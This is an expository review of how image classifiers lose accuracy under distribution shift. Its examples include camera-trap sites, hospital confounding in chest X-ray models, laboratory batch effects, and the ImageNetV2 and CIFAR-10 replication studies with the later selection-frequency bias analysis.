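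Norman, Bischoff and colleagues (2023), in *Can CNN-based species classification generalise across variation in habitat*, examined a single survey in Malaysian Borneo that used one model of camera. Ecologists had graded the forest around each camera on a five-step scale, from undisturbed forest to open ground. The team split the images into training and test sets in two ways. The first kept each burst within one set but allowed images from the same camera in both, and the second held out whole cameras for testing.

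They scored the networks by macro F1. The F1 score of a class is the harmonic mean of its precision and recall, and macro F1 is the average over classes, so a rare species counts as much as a common one. Networks trained on whole images from one grade of forest had these average scores:

| Test images | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| Same cameras, same grade of forest | 0.76 |
| New cameras, same grade of forest | 0.32 |
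| New cameras, different grade of forest | 0.27 |

Most of the loss came with changing the camera location, and changing the habitat added only a little. The two divisions used different rules to choose their 14 classes, so the measured drop between locations is approximate, but it is too large for this to matter much. A different camera model cannot explain the drop either.

When Norman and colleagues trained on four forest grades instead of one, keeping the number of training images constant, the score on unseen grades rose from 0.27 to 0.41. The extra grades probably also brought in more cameras, so the improvement may not come from habitat itself.

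Cropping helped more, raising the score on the remaining grade from 0.41 to 0.73 when the other four were used in training. As in Beery and colleagues' experiment, the benefit could come from less background or from the animal appearing larger. Cropping also depends on a detector, which sometimes missed animals only partly in the frame. When the team counted those misses as errors, accuracy fell by 5 points for the classifier that used crops and by 1 point for the one that used whole images.

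Habitat can matter even for a model with far more training data. In *DeepForestVisionV2*, Magaldi, d'Audiffret and colleagues (2027) trained a classifier for African tropical forests on about 1.5 million photographs and 243,000 videos. In tests in a Ugandan national park, it was 89% accurate on videos from the forest interior and 72% on videos from riverbanks. The project that recorded the test videos had also supplied about two thirds of the training videos, so the forest interior may simply have been more familiar. The riverbank test is also fairly small, at 1,016 videos, and includes birds and semi-aquatic animals that seldom appear under closed canopy.

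### Cameras, flash and infrared

At night, some camera traps fire a white flash and record in colour, while others use infrared light and record in greyscale. The coat colours that distinguish two species by day can disappear in infrared images.

Inoshita, Hisayama and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of switching between colour and infrared images using *SATOYAMACT*, a data set of 12,642 cropped animal images from three regions of Japan. They tested only sika deer, so that differences between species could not affect the results. A classifier trained on daytime colour images recognised 63% of the deer in infrared images, and one trained on infrared images recognised 75% of the deer in colour images. These figures show that going from colour to infrared is harder than the reverse, but measuring how much the switch reduces accuracy would also require scores for training and testing under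 the same light.

Equipment can also differ within what most records would list as one site. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained a network to tell whether a portable chest X-ray came from the wards or the emergency department of Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. It classified all 6,254 test images correctly. They later found that the two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and that the archive stored the emergency department's images with black and white reversed. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%), so a diagnostic model could have gained accuracy by recognising the machine.

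### Class frequencies

Suppose a detector finds 90% of the images that contain a certain species and gives a false alarm on 2% of the images that do not. A park tests it at a site where the species appears in 20% of images, then uses it at another where the species appears in 1%. The animals look the same at both. For 10,000 images from each site, the results would be:

| | First site (20%) | Second site (1%) |
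|---|---|---|
| Images with the species | 2,000 | 100 |
| Correct detections | 1,800 | 90 |
| False alarms | 160 | 198 |
| Precision | 92% | 31% |
| F1 score | 0.91 | 0.46 |
| Accuracy | 96.4% | 97.9% |

In general, if π is the share of images that contain the species, r the recall and f the false-alarm rate, then

precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π)).

As π falls, the first term in the denominator shrinks and the second grows, so false alarms eventually outnumber correct detections. This is pure label shift, and it looks like a failure when measured by F1, which halves. Accuracy, however, rises slightly because the second site has more images without the species, which the detector usually classifies correctly.

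To check for label shift, an evaluator can compare r and f at the two sites. If both are stable and only precision has changed, the change in class mix is enough to explain it. If recall has fallen from 90% to 60%, label shift alone does not explain the drop. With many classes, the evaluator can take the error for each class at the old site, weight it by the class frequencies at the new one, and see how much of the observed error remains unexplained. This is difficult for rare species, because ten images are too few to tell a recall of 90% from one of 70%.

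Sites normally differ a lot in their mix of classes. *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* (2026) lists 32 cameras, each with images of 7 to 17 classes, and the mix at a single camera also changes over time.

A new site may also have a class that the model has no label for. The classifier must then mislabel those images or discard them, and more training on the existing labels won't fix this. An earlier version of Magaldi and colleagues' classifier had no label for goats. They tested it on 146 videos from the edge of the park, where it was meant to warn farmers of primates raiding their crops, and it produced 11 false alarms. The new version, which has a goat label, produced none but missed five groups of primates, compared with three for the old one.

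### Sites that predict the label

Differences in class frequency are more harmful when the images also reveal where they came from. If one hospital has many pneumonia patients and another has few, a model can guess the diagnosis by recognising the hospital.

Zech and colleagues tested for this with 158,323 chest X-rays from three sources. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai, 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% of those from a network of hospitals in Indiana. They measured performance by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen positive image a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5. A model trained on both Mount Sinai and NIH images had these results:

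| Test images | AUC |
|---|---|
| Mount Sinai and NIH together | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana | 0.815 |

The model did at least as well in Indiana as at either of the hospitals it had trained on, so the drop from 0.931 to 0.815 does not show a failure to generalise. The 0.931 is misleading because it comes from a combined test, where a model can score well just by telling the two sources apart. Zech and colleagues calculated that ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, whatever the lungs look like, achieves an AUC of 0.861. An evaluator can therefore detect the problem without outside data by scoring each source separately and checking whether the combined score is much higher than the separate scores.

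The model could easily have learned this rule. A separate network correctly identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. Technicians place a metal marker on the patient to show left and right, and these markers differ between hospitals. But the network could also identify the hospital from most other regions of the image.

To show that the difference in pneumonia rates was responsible, the team built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from NIH, each with an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. When both hospitals had a rate of 5%, the AUC was 0.739 on the combined test and 0.732 in Indiana, which supplied no training data. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on the combined test but fell to 0.641 in Indiana. This is unusually good causal evidence, because the team changed only how the cases were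 divided between the hospitals.

AUC also fell when a model trained at Mount Sinai or NIH was tested at the other hospital. Class frequencies cannot explain this drop, because AUC within a single hospital does not depend on how common the disease is. A model trained only at Mount Sinai had an AUC of 0.802 there and 0.717 at NIH, and one trained only at NIH had an AUC of 0.750 there and 0.695 at Mount Sinai. The Indiana AUC of 0.815 is less certain (95% interval 0.745 to 0.885), because only 39 of the images from Indiana were positive.

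Early X-ray research on COVID-19 often had an extreme form of this problem, because the patients came from one source and the controls from another. *Machine learning applied on chest x-ray can aid in the diagnosis* points out that most published studies took their controls from a collection of X-rays of children aged one to five. A model could tell these children from adults with COVID-19 by skeleton size.

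*Evaluation of deep learning for COVID‐19 diagnosis* reports on a network that was trained to distinguish COVID-19 X-rays from normal ones taken from one database, then tested with normal X-rays from another. The network recognised 96% of the COVID-19 cases but also classified essentially all of the healthy people as infected. Near-perfect recall with a specificity (the share of negatives correctly identified) close to zero is a strong sign that a model has learned to recognise which database an image came from.

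A change of source does not always cause a large drop in accuracy. *Ensemble localized patch residual convolution neural networks for pneumonia detection* (2026) describes a model developed on X-rays from a children's hospital in Guangzhou and reports 93% accuracy on a separate public collection. One outside collection is weak evidence about hospitals in general.

### Labelling practice

Two sites can use the same class names but apply them differently. This form of concept shift can lower a model's score even if the model recognises the same things as before.

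In the pneumonia study, for example, a program labeled Mount Sinai's images from radiologists' written reports and counted an image as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. The other two sources were stricter. Zech and colleagues think that both this looser rule and Mount Sinai's sicker patients contributed to the hospital's pneumonia rate of 34.2%, so part of the apparent difference in disease between sites may come from the labeling.

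Stricter labels may also have lowered scores in *Accurate and intelligent diagnosis of pediatric pneumonia using X-ray images*. The study ran the same experiments on a public collection from Guangzhou and on images from a hospital in Hainan, which bases its diagnoses on tests for the pathogen as well as on X-rays and symptoms. On the Hainan images, the average F1 score was up to 0.19 lower and the score for viral pneumonia up to 0.32 lower. The patients and machines also differed between the two sets, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of labelling.

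A cleaner test keeps the images fixed. *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* defines the positive and control classes in different ways for the same group of patients from Leeds. One definition counts other kinds of pneumonia as positive along with COVID-19. Any difference in score must then come from the definitions.

Experts labeling wildlife images disagree most often about whether to name the animal at all. Inoshita and colleagues had two experts independently label the same 1,000 crops, and the experts agreed on 77.7% of them. When both named a species, they agreed 94.8% of the time. Of the 223 disagreements, 190 involved the labels "unknown" or "no animal", most often because one expert wrote "unknown" where the other wrote "sika deer". If these experts had worked at different sites, a model trained on one expert's labels would have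 seemed to find too many or too few deer at the other's site.

Inoshita and colleagues later gave species names to 1,863 crops they had first marked as uncertain. The range of macro F1 across individual camera placements then rose from 0.38–0.79 to 0.53–0.88. They attribute the increase to better training data for the less common species. That is plausible, but the relabelling also changed the test images, so the two sets of scores are not strictly comparable.

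### Tissue slides and repeated laboratory batches

Wildlife camera sites differ from each other in many ways, and so do hospitals, which makes it hard to know how much a more careful protocol would help. Two more tightly controlled data sets in the WILDS benchmark give some idea.

Camelyon17 consists of small patches from microscope slides of lymph nodes, ten slides from each of five Dutch hospitals. The task is to say whether a patch contains tumour tissue. Laboratories stain tissue before scanning it, and differences in staining are the main source of variation between hospitals. Networks trained on three of the hospitals were on average 93.2% accurate on other patches from those hospitals and 70.3% accurate on patches from another hospital. Half of the patches in each set contain tumour, so label shift can't explain the drop.

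The difference of 22.9 points probably overstates the effect of an ordinary change of hospital. The 93.2% was measured on patches from the same slides as the training patches, so the networks had already trained on tissue from those patients. The test hospital was also chosen because its slides looked the most distinctive. At the fourth hospital, used for validation, accuracy was 84.9%. Accuracy at the test hospital also had a standard deviation of 6.4 points between training runs that differed only in their random starting point.

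A second comparison avoids the overlap in slides but still uses the distinctive hospital. The makers moved one of the test hospital's ten slides into the training set and scored the networks on the other nine. Average accuracy rose from 71.0% to 82.9%. The nine slides were the same in both cases, so at least 11.9 points of the original error came from unfamiliarity with the hospital rather than harder tissue.

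RxRx1, a collection of microscope images of human cells, comes closest to identical conditions. The company Recursion ran the same experiment 51 times in one automated laboratory and tried to control variables such as temperature, humidity and reagent concentration. In each batch, it treated cells with 1,108 small RNA molecules, most of which appear once, and a set of controls. The model has to identify from the image which of 1,139 treatments the cells received. The mix of treatments is almost the same in every batch, and so is the mix of cell types in the training and test sets.

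The laboratory tried to make all batches alike, but networks trained on 33 batches were only 29.9% accurate on 14 new ones. When the makers replaced some of the training images with images from those 14 batches, keeping the total the same, accuracy on the remaining images from those batches was 39.8%. The 9.9-point gap is therefore due to not training on images from the new batches.

Part of the difference in accuracy may come from testing the networks on wells they had not seen. A well is a small dish that holds one treated group of cells. Recursion photographed two areas of each well, and the dataset's makers put one in the training set and the other in the test set. The networks with 39.8% accuracy had therefore seen a neighbouring patch of the same cells.

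Batch effects are hard to remove because they can resemble the effects of treatment. A more concentrated growth medium can make cells multiply, and so can a gene that promotes growth. A correction that removed every difference between batches could also remove some real biological differences.

### Region, placement and lighting in one data set

Most studies vary one factor or let several vary together. Inoshita and colleagues set out to test region, camera placement and lighting on the same animals. Their images come from *satoyama*, the mixture of farmland and woodland around Japanese villages, where deer, boar and macaques damage crops. About three quarters are infrared images taken at night. To test the effect of region, the team trained on two regions to distinguish five common species and tested on the third, holding out each region in turn.

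They tried four models. Two were linear classifiers on the fixed features of a pretrained network, either BioCLIP, which specialises in biology, or the more general DINOv2. They retrained the other two networks in full. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and its last column is the difference between the accuracy for Wakayama and the average for the other two regions.

| Model | Mie | Shizuoka | Wakayama | Shortfall at Wakayama (points) |
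|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioCLIP features | 83.9 | 81.6 | 59.3 | 23.5 |
| DINOv2 features | 97.5 | 95.5 | 80.3 | 16.2 |
| Retrained vision transformer | 88.4 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 19.6 |
| Retrained BioCLIP | 86.1 | 93.4 | 62.8 | 27.0 |

All three regions were new to the model when it was tested on them, so this gap of 16 to 27 points shows that Wakayama was harder than the other two. It does not measure how much accuracy a model loses when it moves from a familiar site to Wakayama.

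Special training methods did not solve the problem. Two of them, CORAL and DANN, push a network to represent images from different regions in similar ways, and both lowered macro F1 at Wakayama. A third, GroupDRO, concentrates on whichever training group has the highest error. It reduced the gap in macro F1 from 0.143 to 0.085 because the score at Mie fell from 0.536 to 0.430, while the score at Wakayama barely changed (0.371 to 0.375). A fourth, SWAD, averages a network's parameters over the course of training, and it changed accuracy at Wakayama by less than half a point.

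The camera placement results from Inoshita and colleagues give some reason to doubt their conclusion that the difficulty is inherent in the data. The vision transformer was 72.5% accurate in Wakayama after training on the other two regions. When they trained it on images from Wakayama, leaving out one camera placement at a time, it was between 78.4% and 97.5% accurate at the missing placement. This test is easier because the placements are close together, but it suggests that much of the shortfall comes from a lack of Wakayama images in training. The linear classifier on BioCLIP features benefited much less, with accuracies from 47.2% to 76.0% at the missing placements, so perhaps those features do not capture what distinguishes the animals there.

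The cause of the shortfall is still unclear. The images from Mie are photographs, while those from Wakayama and Shizuoka are frames from videos, so a difference between Mie and either of the others could come from the region or the format. The team checked this by training on one video region and testing on the other. Accuracy was 53.1% at Wakayama and 83.6% at Shizuoka, so format cannot explain the whole shortfall.

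Differences in class frequencies are another possible cause. Raccoon dogs dominate at Mie, deer and macaques at Shizuoka, and deer and boar at Wakayama. A model trained without Wakayama has probably seen relatively few boar, and the classifier labelled some boar, hares and raccoon dogs there as deer with 97 to 99% confidence. Comparing recall for each species across the regions would help separate this cause from the others.

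Inoshita and colleagues recommend letting the model abstain when it is unsure and sending those images to an expert. With the BioCLIP features, accepting only the more confident half of the predictions raised accuracy at Wakayama from 59.3% to 81.5%, but left half the images to be checked by hand. The confidence scores were also less reliable at Wakayama, the difficult site. A standard correction, which rescales all the scores by a single factor, made them more accurate at Mie and Shizuoka but less accurate at Wakayama. When only the more confident half was accepted, 1.3% of the accepted predictions were wrong at Mie and 18.5% at Wakayama, so testing the rule only at Mie would have understated the errors at Wakayama.

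## Repeating a benchmark's own recipe: ImageNet and CIFAR-10

The comparisons so far all involved a deliberate change of camera, hospital, region or laboratory batch. Scores can also fall when researchers try to keep everything the same. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, collected new test images for ImageNet and CIFAR-10 by following the original procedures as closely as they could. Every model they tested did worse on the new images. The best ImageNet model lost 11 points, about half the camera-trap gap for whole images.

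They had originally set out to investigate whether models had become tuned to the test images. Researchers had been comparing models on those same images for almost ten years, often choosing settings by test score.

### Rebuilding the test sets

CIFAR-10 consists of 60,000 colour pictures, each 32 pixels square, in ten classes such as frog, ship and truck. Its makers took them from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million pictures that search engines had returned for about 75,000 nouns. Students picked out suitable pictures and the researchers checked them. Recht and colleagues repeated the process in five steps:

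1. They found each CIFAR-10 picture in Tiny Images and noted the search word that had produced it. For the airplane class, the most common word was "stealth bomber".
2. One of them played the student. For the 25 most common words in each class, this person looked at the existing CIFAR-10 pictures and then chose similar ones from the rest of Tiny Images, about 9,000 in all.
3. Another played the researcher and removed unclear pictures.
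4. They drew about 2,000 of the remaining pictures at random, giving each search word the same share as in CIFAR-10.
5. They removed near-copies of CIFAR-10 pictures and of each other, and drew replacements.

For ImageNet, Recht et al. modelled their new test set on the validation set of 50,000 images in 1,000 classes, which most papers use as a test set. Almost all of the original images come from Flickr. They searched Flickr for the names of each class, mostly among photographs from the year after the original collection ended. They sorted the results by upload date because Flickr's relevance ranking might depend on a model trained on ImageNet. This gave 208,145 candidate images.

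Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk then saw grids of 48 images and ticked those that showed a given class. At least ten workers judged each image, and the share who ticked it is its selection frequency. The team had also put original ImageNet images in the grids, so they could estimate the distribution of selection frequencies in each original class. They then drew ten new images per class to match that distribution. For example, if 40% of the original goldfish images had a frequency between 0.6 and 0.8, four of the ten new ones would too.

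Finally, they compared every new image with originals of the same class and replaced mistakes and near-copies over 33 rounds. They ran no models on either test set until it was final. The new ImageNet test set, ImageNetV2, has 10,000 images with an average selection frequency of 0.73, compared with 0.71 for the originals.

### The drops and the fitted lines

Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by about 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. The table gives examples, from the best models to some of the weakest.

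| Benchmark | Model | Original accuracy (%) | New accuracy (%) | Drop (points) | Rank, original → new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4 | 95.5 | 2.9 | 1 → 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 93.5 | 85.2 | 8.3 | 23 → 24 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features | 83.3 | 67.9 | 15.4 | 34 → 34 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9 | 72.2 | 10.7 | 1 → 3 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 11.3 | 21 → 21 |
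| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 12.5 | 64 → 64 |

On each benchmark, a straight line predicts the new accuracy well from the original one:

CIFAR-10: new = 1.69 × original − 72.7

ImageNet: new = 1.11 × original − 20.2

For ResNet-152, the second line gives 1.11 × 78.3 − 20.2 = 66.7%, and its actual score was 67.0%.

Both slopes are greater than 1, so a model that was one point better on the original images was on average 1.69 points better on the new ones for CIFAR-10 and 1.11 points better for ImageNet. Better models therefore lost fewer points, which Recht and colleagues take as a sign that they are more robust. The relative increase in error suggests the opposite, as it did when Beery and colleagues cropped their images. The best CIFAR-10 model's error rose by 181%, from 1.6% to 4.5%, while the weakest model's rose by 92%, from 16.7% to 32.1%.

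### Three possible causes

Let P now be the process behind the original test set and Q the one behind the new set, and let R̂_old and R̂_new be a model's errors on the two sets. Adding and subtracting the expected errors R(f; P) and R(f; Q) splits the increase into three parts:

R̂_new − R̂_old = [R(f; P) − R̂_old] + [R(f; Q) − R(f; P)] + [R̂_new − R(f; Q)].

Recht and colleagues call the first bracket the adaptivity gap. It is the amount by which the original test score overstates a model's accuracy because people used that score to develop the model. The second is the distribution gap, the effect of any systematic difference between P and Q. The third is sampling error, which depends on which images happened to end up in the new test set. Recht and colleagues call this third term the "generalization gap", a confusing name here because it is unrelated to how well a model generalises to new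 sources.

Sampling error is not the main cause of the drop in accuracy. The models were built without the new images, and with 10,000 of them, even the 99.99% confidence interval for accuracy extends at most two percentage points either way. Every ImageNet model lost more than that.

The adaptivity gap is harder to assess. Choosing the model with the best test score favours lucky models as well as good ones. If a hundred models all had a true error of 20% and made their mistakes independently, luck would inflate the best score on 50,000 images by only about half a percentage point. But years of adjusting models to the same images could inflate scores more.

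The models' ranking hardly changed on the new images, and later models' leads over older ones grew in percentage points. None of the 34 CIFAR-10 models moved more than four places, and the top four kept their positions. Tuning to the original test sets should have inflated the scores of later models most, because they came after more rounds of it. Their leads would then have shrunk on the new images, and some would have fallen behind older models. A line fitted to the new scores against the original ones would have had a slope below 1 or flattened out at the top.

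This argument excludes overfitting that grows over time, but the team acknowledges that overfitting could still have inflated every model's score by the same amount, which would leave the ranking intact. In another experiment that bears on this possibility, they moved the original test images into the training set, held out an equal number of training images instead, and retrained the models. If only the original test images had become unusually easy for the models, accuracy should have been lower on the held-out images than on the original test set. For one CIFAR-10 network, accuracy on the held-out images was 93.5% to 94.0% over five trials, compared with 93.6% on the original test set and 84.9% on the new one. A similar experiment on ImageNet gave the same result. Developers may have tuned their settings on the training images too, so the test isn't conclusive, but it leaves the distribution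 gap as the most likely cause.

It also shows that no reshuffling of the original images would have revealed the drop.

### How two similar test sets can differ

The CIFAR-10 experiments ruled out several simple explanations for the drop in accuracy on the new images. About 800 of the 10,000 original test images are near-copies of training images. A model with 93% accuracy overall and 100% on the near-copies would still get 92.4% on the rest, so the near-copies account for only 0.6 of a point. Retuning one network's settings for the new images raised its accuracy on them from 85.3% to 85.8%. Adding half of the new images to the training set raised accuracy on the other half from 84.9% to 85.1% in one trial and 85.4% in another.

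The team also trained networks to tell the original and new CIFAR-10 test images apart. The best was right 53.1% of the time, when guessing gives 50%. The two sets were nearly indistinguishable, unlike Torralba and Efros's data sets, yet typical CIFAR-10 classifiers were still about 8 points less accurate on the new images. Failing to detect a difference between two data sets is therefore weak evidence that a model will do equally well on both, although the networks trained to tell these sets apart had only 3,200 images to learn from.

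People did not seem to find the new images harder. Nine graduate students labelled the images that the most models got wrong in each set, and their accuracy averaged 0.8 points higher on the new ones. Recht and colleagues describe this result as preliminary, since it involved only 115 new images.

For ImageNet, the team found that the rule for using the workers' ticks mattered a great deal. They built two more test sets from the same Flickr candidates, changing only that rule.

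| Rule for choosing ten images per class | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Match the original distribution (ImageNetV2) | 0.73 | −11.8 |
| Choose from images with a frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 |
| Take the images with the highest frequency | 0.93 | +2.1 |

The team removed incorrect images from all three sets, and each set fits the description "Flickr photographs that crowd workers have checked". Yet average accuracy varied by 14 points across the sets, about the same as the range across nearly all the neural networks they tested. Test sets can therefore share the same nominal conditions and still differ enough in difficulty to hide years of progress.

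A simple model shows how a change in difficulty could produce the pattern of drops. Suppose that each image has a difficulty τ and each model an ability a, and that the model classifies the image correctly with probability Φ(a − τ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If difficulties in a test set are normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², the model's accuracy is

Φ( (a − μ) / √(1 + σ²) ).

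Applying the inverse Φ⁻¹ to the accuracies gives (a − μ) / √(1 + σ²), which is linear in a. The models therefore fall on a single straight line when their transformed scores on the new test set are plotted against those on the original. If only the mean difficulty has risen, every transformed score falls by the same amount. The drops on ImageNet were roughly equal, at 0.36 for PNASNet, 0.34 for ResNet-152 and 0.31 for AlexNet. Recht and colleagues offer this mathematical model as an illustration and warn against taking it for the true explanation. It also does not explain why the new images should be harder when their selection frequencies match those of the originals.

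### Matching images on a noisy measurement

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, trace most of the ImageNet drop to the matching of selection frequencies. An image's true selection frequency is the share of all potential workers who would select it, and ten workers give only a rough estimate. For example, an image that 60% of workers would select will sometimes be selected by eight or nine out of ten.

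These errors did not cancel out, because the originals and the candidates differed. The originals had already passed a filter when ImageNet was built, so most had high true frequencies. The candidates were raw search results, many of them poor. A candidate with eight ticks is therefore more likely than an original with eight ticks to be a worse image that received extra ticks by chance.

Engstrom and colleagues compare this to matching two piles of coins. The coins in pile A are rigged to always land heads, and those in pile B are fair. To find coins in B that behave like those in A, someone flips each coin ten times and keeps the B coins that land heads every time, about one in 1,024. These coins have the same record as the coins in A, but in ten more flips each would land heads about five times. No analysis of the original flips can reveal this difference, because they are all heads in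 both groups.

We can calculate the size of the effect in a simple case. Let s be an image's true selection frequency. Suppose s follows a Beta(α, β) distribution among the candidates, with density proportional to s^(α−1) (1 − s)^(β−1), and a Beta(α + 1, β) distribution among the originals. With α = β = 2, the average of s is 0.5 for candidates and 0.6 for originals.

If s were known exactly, one could match the originals by keeping each candidate with a probability proportional to the ratio of the two densities. Here the ratio is 2s, so the weight ranges from 0 for an image that nobody would tick to 2 for one that everybody would tick.

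In practice, one knows only that k of 10 workers ticked the image, so the weight has to be the ratio of the chances of seeing k ticks in the two groups. This works out as (k + 2)/7. An image with true frequency s gets 10s ticks on average, so its average weight is

(10s + 2)/7 = (10/14) × 2s + (4/14) × 1.

The first term contains the correct weight, 2s, and the second gives every candidate the same weight. About 71% of the new test set therefore comes from the intended distribution and 29% from the unfiltered candidates. Its average true frequency is 0.57 instead of 0.6. An image that nobody would tick has a weight of 0.29 when it should have a weight of 0.

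With n workers, the intended share is n/(n + α + β), so adding workers reduces the bias, but no finite number removes it. In this example, the share rises to 91% with 40 workers, and reaching 99% would take 396.

To find out whether this had happened to ImageNetV2, the team asked 40 workers to judge each new image and each image in a sample of the originals. The average selection frequency was 80.7% for ImageNetV2 and 85.2% for the originals, so the new images were harder to accept, although they had seemed slightly easier. Both figures are higher than in 2019, probably because the team used only workers with good records and paid them more.

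That change of procedure cannot explain two further results from the 2019 data. When Engstrom and colleagues repeated the matching with five workers' judgements and checked it with the other workers' judgements, the average frequency was 0.71 among the five used for matching and 0.69 among the others. Matching with five workers instead of ten also widened the accuracy gap from 12 to 14 points, as expected if noise in the frequencies was making the new set harder.

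### What is left of the drop

Engstrom and colleagues then estimated how accurate models would be if ImageNetV2 had the same true selection frequencies as the original set, by giving more weight to the kinds of images that ImageNetV2 had too few of. When they treated the 40-worker frequencies as exact, this reweighting reduced the average drop in accuracy from 11.7 points to 5.7. But those frequencies are noisy too, so some of the bias remained.

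They corrected for it in two ways. The jackknife, which estimates bias by leaving out one worker at a time and measuring how the answer changes, gave a drop of 4.6 points. A statistical model of the true frequencies gave a drop of 3.6 points, plus or minus 1.5. By the second estimate, the mismatch in selection frequency accounts for 8.1 of the 11.7 points.

The correction also changed the slope of the fitted line, from 1.13 to 1.01 with an uncertainty of 0.09. The argument against overfitting still holds, because growing overfitting would push the slope below 1. However, the slope is no longer evidence that better models gain extra points on new images.

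ResNet-152 still gets a third of the ImageNetV2 images wrong, and both teams agree that these images are harder than the originals. Recht and colleagues suspected that the cause was small variations in human annotation that are difficult to control, whereas Engstrom and colleagues found a predictable error in the matching that explains most of the drop. Because of this error, ImageNetV2 is not quite a faithful copy of ImageNet, so it is weaker evidence that models fail on a faithful copy of their benchmark.

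The remaining 3.6 points could come from overfitting, other differences between the images, chance, or bias that the correction missed. The correction doesn't account for some workers ticking images more readily than others. Also, two groups of workers, years apart and perhaps with different standards, had approved the original images, while only one group had approved the new ones.

Selection frequency is also an imperfect measure of difficulty for a model. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) reports that models are usually, but not always, more accurate on classes with higher selection frequencies. A worker can easily confirm that a picture of a cluttered desk contains a mouse, but a model has to predict which object on the desk the label refers to.

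### Collecting a matched test set

The same bias can arise whenever someone chooses new images to match old ones using an uncertain measurement. Suppose a hospital wants a second set of chest X-rays with the same severity of disease as its first, and a radiologist grades each image once. If the first set came from a specialist ward and the candidates come from general admissions, more of the candidates graded "severe" than of the original images with that grade will be milder cases that the radiologist graded too high. The second set will then show fainter signs of disease than the first, even though the grades match, and a model may do worse on it.

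The most useful precaution is to reserve some judgements for comparing the finished sets. The same people should judge old and new images together, without knowing which are which. Narrowing the candidates beforehand with separate judgements also helps. When Engstrom and colleagues kept only candidates that at least two of four other workers had ticked before matching the rest, models scored about 3 points higher on the resulting test set, although the selection frequencies used for matching were almost the same.

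When the rule for choosing images is partly arbitrary, researchers can build several test sets with different rules to see how much the choice matters. It is better still to avoid having to match a new test set to the original. Recht and colleagues suggest that benchmark makers set aside a random part of the original collection and keep it hidden for several years. A later drop in accuracy on that part could not come from a change in how people collected or labelled the images.

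The ImageNet results suggest collecting fresh images at some familiar sites when testing at new ones. If a developer compares an old test set from familiar cameras with a new one from unfamiliar cameras, the difference in accuracy includes any effect of repeating the collection. Having the same people select and label fresh images from both groups of cameras would separate that effect from the effect of changing sites.

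### Images with several correct labels

ImageNet's usual score counts only one label per image as correct, even if the image shows several of the 1,000 classes. Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, argue that this explains much of the drop in accuracy on ImageNetV2. The 315 models they tested lost about 6 to 14 points by the usual score. When any valid label counted as correct, the models lost 0 to 11 points, and 78 of them lost less than one point.

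The comparison depends on how thoroughly people listed the valid labels in each set. About 48% of the ImageNetV2 images had more than one valid label, compared with about 16% of the originals, but the two sets of labels came from different projects. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled all 50,000 originals and found more than one class in 33.3% of them. An earlier study that Anzaku and colleagues cite examined 1,000 images from each set and found more than one class in 30.0% of the originals and 34.4% of the images from a version of ImageNetV2.

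The true difference may therefore be much smaller than 48% against 16%. If ImageNetV2 was labelled more generously, more of the models' answers would count as correct there, and the drop would shrink for that reason alone. A single team would have to relabel both sets by the same rules to find out how much of the reduction is real.

The best model tested on ImageNetV2 in 2019 scored 72.2%. By 2021 the best score was 80.5%, according to *Automated Cleanup of the ImageNet Dataset* (2021). On the line fitted in 2019, that score corresponds to 90.7% on the original images, so models still appeared to do worse on ImageNetV2.

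Volkov and colleagues checked the labels with two more recent models, OpenAI's general model GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2, which was trained on images and text. The two models agreed on 6,801 ImageNetV2 images, and their shared answer contradicted the label in 11.15% of these. On the original images, their shared answer contradicted the corrected label 4.74% of the time. Assuming the models make real mistakes equally often on both sets, the team attribute the excess to bad labels and estimate that at least 436 ImageNetV2 images are mislabelled.

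That assumption is questionable here, because the new images may well be harder and so cause more real mistakes. The corrected labels for the original images also allow several answers per image, while the ImageNetV2 labels allow only one, so some of the 436 may be correctly labelled images in which the models named a different object. Volkov and colleagues also found about 12% of the original labels to be wrong.

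### New photographs of the same places

Replacing a photograph with another of the same place can be enough to lower a model's score. *AcrossPlace* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can find a street scene from a written description, which another model had written from a single source photograph. In one test, the correct answer was the source photograph. In the other, it was a separate photograph of the same place, typically taken about four years earlier or later and from a direction about 10 degrees different.

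Both tests used the same descriptions, the same 1,349 places and the same number of photographs to choose from. A SigLIP2 model with extra training on street scenes ranked the correct photograph first for 19.69% of descriptions when it was the source, but for only 12.31% when it was the separate photograph, a drop of 7.4 points (95% interval 5.5 to 9.2). When the model instead had to find the description that fits a photograph, its score fell from 18.73% to 10.30%.

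Without the extra training, the model's score for finding photographs fell by only 0.8 points, from 5.71% to 4.89%, and the interval for the drop included zero. The model scored low on both tests, so its score had little room to fall. With 8,425 places in cities absent from training, its score fell more clearly, from 2.99% to 1.27%, and the specially trained model's score fell from 7.49% to 3.11%.

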